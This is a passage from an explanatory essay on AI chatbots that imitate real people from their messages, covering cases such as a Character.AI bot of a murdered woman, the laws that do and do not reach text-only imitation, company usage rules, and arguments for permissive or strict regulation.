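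These numbers come from simulated people and probably exaggerate the leakage. The model that wrote the questions had instructions to work each user's profile into both the topic and the phrasing, so the conversations contained more clues than real ones would. GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the systems tested. The study had no human judges, so a high vocabulary gain shows that an agent used the expected expressions, but not that it could fool a friend. The comparison between defences is more trustworthy than the absolute figures because the same exaggeration affects every row.

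### The dead and their families

Drew Crecente's daughter Jennifer was murdered in 2006. About 18 years later, a Google alert led him to a chatbot on Character.AI, a site where users create characters to talk to. It had her full name and yearbook photo, according to The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024). A user had made it without asking the family.

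Nothing suggests that the bot talked like Jennifer, but it hurt her father anyway. As in Angwin's case, using the person's name was enough. An accurate imitation can also cause a dispute. Shortly after the death of Zhang Xuefeng, a well-known Chinese adviser on university admissions, somebody published a skill that drew on his books and interviews to answer questions in his voice. Qian and Yu describe the argument that followed over whether this was a memorial or a new kind of appropriation. The skill's maker said it used only public material, so no correspondent's privacy was at stake.

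People can't consent after they die, and their relatives may disagree with each other, as Roman Mazurenko's friends did about his chatbot. Relatives' own interests may also conflict with the dead person's wishes. A mother might want to keep talking to a son who would have hated the idea. The cleanest solution is for people to leave instructions before they die, though most people who die young will not have thought of it.

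### Which laws reach imitation in text

Lawmakers have mostly responded to fake videos and cloned voices, so much of the new law doesn't cover text-only emulations, though some older and more general laws do.

| Law or proposal | What it covers | Does it reach imitation in text? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rule on chatbots | Systems that interact directly with people | Yes, but it requires only disclosure that the system is AI |
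| EU AI Act, rule on deepfakes | Realistic fake images, audio and video | No |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Information about any identifiable living person | Yes, except for purely personal or household use |
| New York Civil Rights Law, section 50 | Name, picture, likeness or voice, used for advertising or trade | Only if it uses the name |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act (2024) | Name, photograph, voice and likeness | Only if it uses the name |
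| California's digital replica laws (2024) | Realistic copies of a voice or visual likeness | No |
| NO FAKES Act, a US federal bill, in its 2025 version | Realistic copies of a voice or visual likeness | No |
| Denmark's 2025 draft amendment to its copyright law | Realistic imitations of physical characteristics, such as face and voice | No |

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design a chatbot so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious. This would help Nadia's friends more than Nadia, because a company could comply by telling everyone that its emulation of her is an AI, without asking for her consent. The rule also seems not to cover a tool that drafts messages for Nadia to send herself, since the tool interacts only with her.

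The GDPR is broader, because a text message about an identifiable person is personal data even without their voice or face. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, used a model fine-tuned to mimic one person's voice as an example of a model that can't count as anonymous. The same reasoning should apply to an adapter trained on Nadia's texts. If so, she could object to it or ask for its deletion under the GDPR.

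But Article 2 excludes processing by an individual "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". If Tom made an emulation of Nadia on his own computer and never showed anyone, he would probably fall under this exemption. If he put it on a public website, he probably would not, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Lindqvist* (2003) that publishing people's details online to an unlimited audience isn't a household activity. A company that supplies the tools for household use must still comply. Wellyanto and colleagues stress that the exemption puts private correspondence outside the law's scope without giving permission to use it. They also doubt that the exemption would cover research like theirs.

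The GDPR doesn't cover dead people's data, though member states may make their own rules. China's Personal Information Protection Law lets close relatives ask to see, correct or delete a dead person's data for their own legitimate interests, unless the person had arranged otherwise. Denmark's draft law would protect a person's physical characteristics for 50 years after death. Qian and Yu doubt that either the GDPR or the Chinese law would cover a worker's tacit knowledge, the most valuable part of their skill, because it is hard to define as data. They also describe a Chinese draft regulation on "digital humans" that would make users share responsibility with service providers for disclosing identity and reviewing content.

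American law relies more on the right of publicity. Schneider (2026), in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, explains that this right covers the use of someone's identity, while copyright covers the copying of their work. New York's law, which dates from 1909, applies to Angwin's case because Grammarly used her name. If the company had sold the same advice as coming from "an investigative journalist", that law would probably not help her.

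California's judge-made version of the right may go further because it protects "identity". In *White v. Samsung* (1992), a federal appeals court allowed the game show host Vanna White to sue over an advertisement that used neither her name nor her picture but showed a robot in a wig and gown beside a game board. By analogy, a chatbot that readers recognised as Angwin from its opinions and phrasing might count as using her identity. In practice, this argument would not help someone whose texting style only her friends would recognise, because the right mainly protects against commercial use.

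Another California law, older than the technology, can apply to emulation. Since 2011 it has been a crime there to credibly impersonate a real person online, without consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. The law covers typed impersonation as well as voice. But a person who emulates Nadia out of affection or curiosity has none of these purposes.

One of California's 2024 laws also deals with overly broad consent. It makes a contract term unenforceable if the term lets a digital replica do work the person would otherwise have done, doesn't give a reasonably specific description of the uses, and was agreed to without a lawyer or union negotiating for the person. The law would fit the Shandong employee's situation well, but it covers only voices and visual likenesses, not emails.

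### What the companies' own rules say

Character.AI removed the bot of Jennifer Crecente because it broke the site's rule against impersonation, according to the AI Incident Database's *Drew Crecente*. The rule predated the bot, and the company acted after the case came to light.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. They give photorealistic images and voices as examples and leave open whether a writing style counts. Anthropic's 2024 usage policy barred customers from using its models to convince someone that they were talking to a human. Under that rule, Allaire's staff can talk to his skill because they know what it is, but nobody could have Nadia's emulation chat with her friends without their knowing what it was. Neither rule does much to stop someone who runs an open-weight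 model on their own computer, as the Princeton and Rutgers researchers did.

Wellyanto and colleagues propose a procedure like the one for copyright complaints, in which a person could file an "identity infringement" claim to have an unauthorised clone taken down. This would work for public clones if the person found out about them. Crecente learned of the clone of his daughter from an alert, and Angwin learned of the clone of herself from a news story. Neither heard from the company first.

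### Permissive rules and strict ones

Some arguments for permissive rules have long been made about writing. Nadia's messages are a record of her own life, and memoirists have long written about their brothers and other relatives without asking all of them for permission. If each of 2,949 correspondents had a veto, nobody could make an emulation of themselves from an ordinary archive, and the research in the Personal Imitation Game would have been impossible. People also have good reasons to make memorials. Jack Manning, who led the Colorado study of chatbots of the dead, told CBS News that his family spent years holding bake sales and 5K runs to honour his sister, and that he hoped technology could help others do something meaningful.

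Most of these laws also leave some room for satire. The AI Act requires only a light form of disclosure for evidently satirical deepfakes, and the NO FAKES bill and the Danish draft make exceptions for parody. In California, someone accused of violating the right of publicity can argue that they transformed the person's likeness into something new, as Knowing Machines explains in its account of a suit over a face-swapping app. A federal judge let that suit proceed, and an appeals court upheld the decision in December 2024, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2024). For a chatbot, this defence should get weaker as the emulation gets better, because a closer copy has less of a parody's exaggeration and adds less that is new.

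The case for strict rules starts from the fact that a memoir is finished once it is published. Tom can read Nadia's memoir and dispute it, but an emulation of Tom would keep answering new questions, in private, from people he has never met. A skill is also a file, so deleting the original leaves the copies in place. The defences that Xiang and colleagues tested had to be in place before anyone made the skill, and even then they only partly worked. Most of the people affected can't object because nobody tells them.

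Making the rules depend on who can talk to the emulation would resolve much of this disagreement. Letting other people talk to it should require the target's consent for that particular use, and those people should always know that it is an emulation. People who wrote to the target should at least be guaranteed that it won't repeat what they said in confidence. Emulations made for one's own use could stay mostly unrestricted, which would protect self-portraits, private mourning and much research. Satirists could do without the target's consent if the audience could tell that it was satire.

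The hardest case for such a rule is an imitation built from a former partner's chat history. Somebody who talks to it every night on his own computer deceives nobody and makes no money from it. His former partner might feel badly wronged if she knew. But to enforce a ban, the authorities would have to inspect what people do with their own old messages, a much larger invasion of privacy than the one the ban was meant to prevent.
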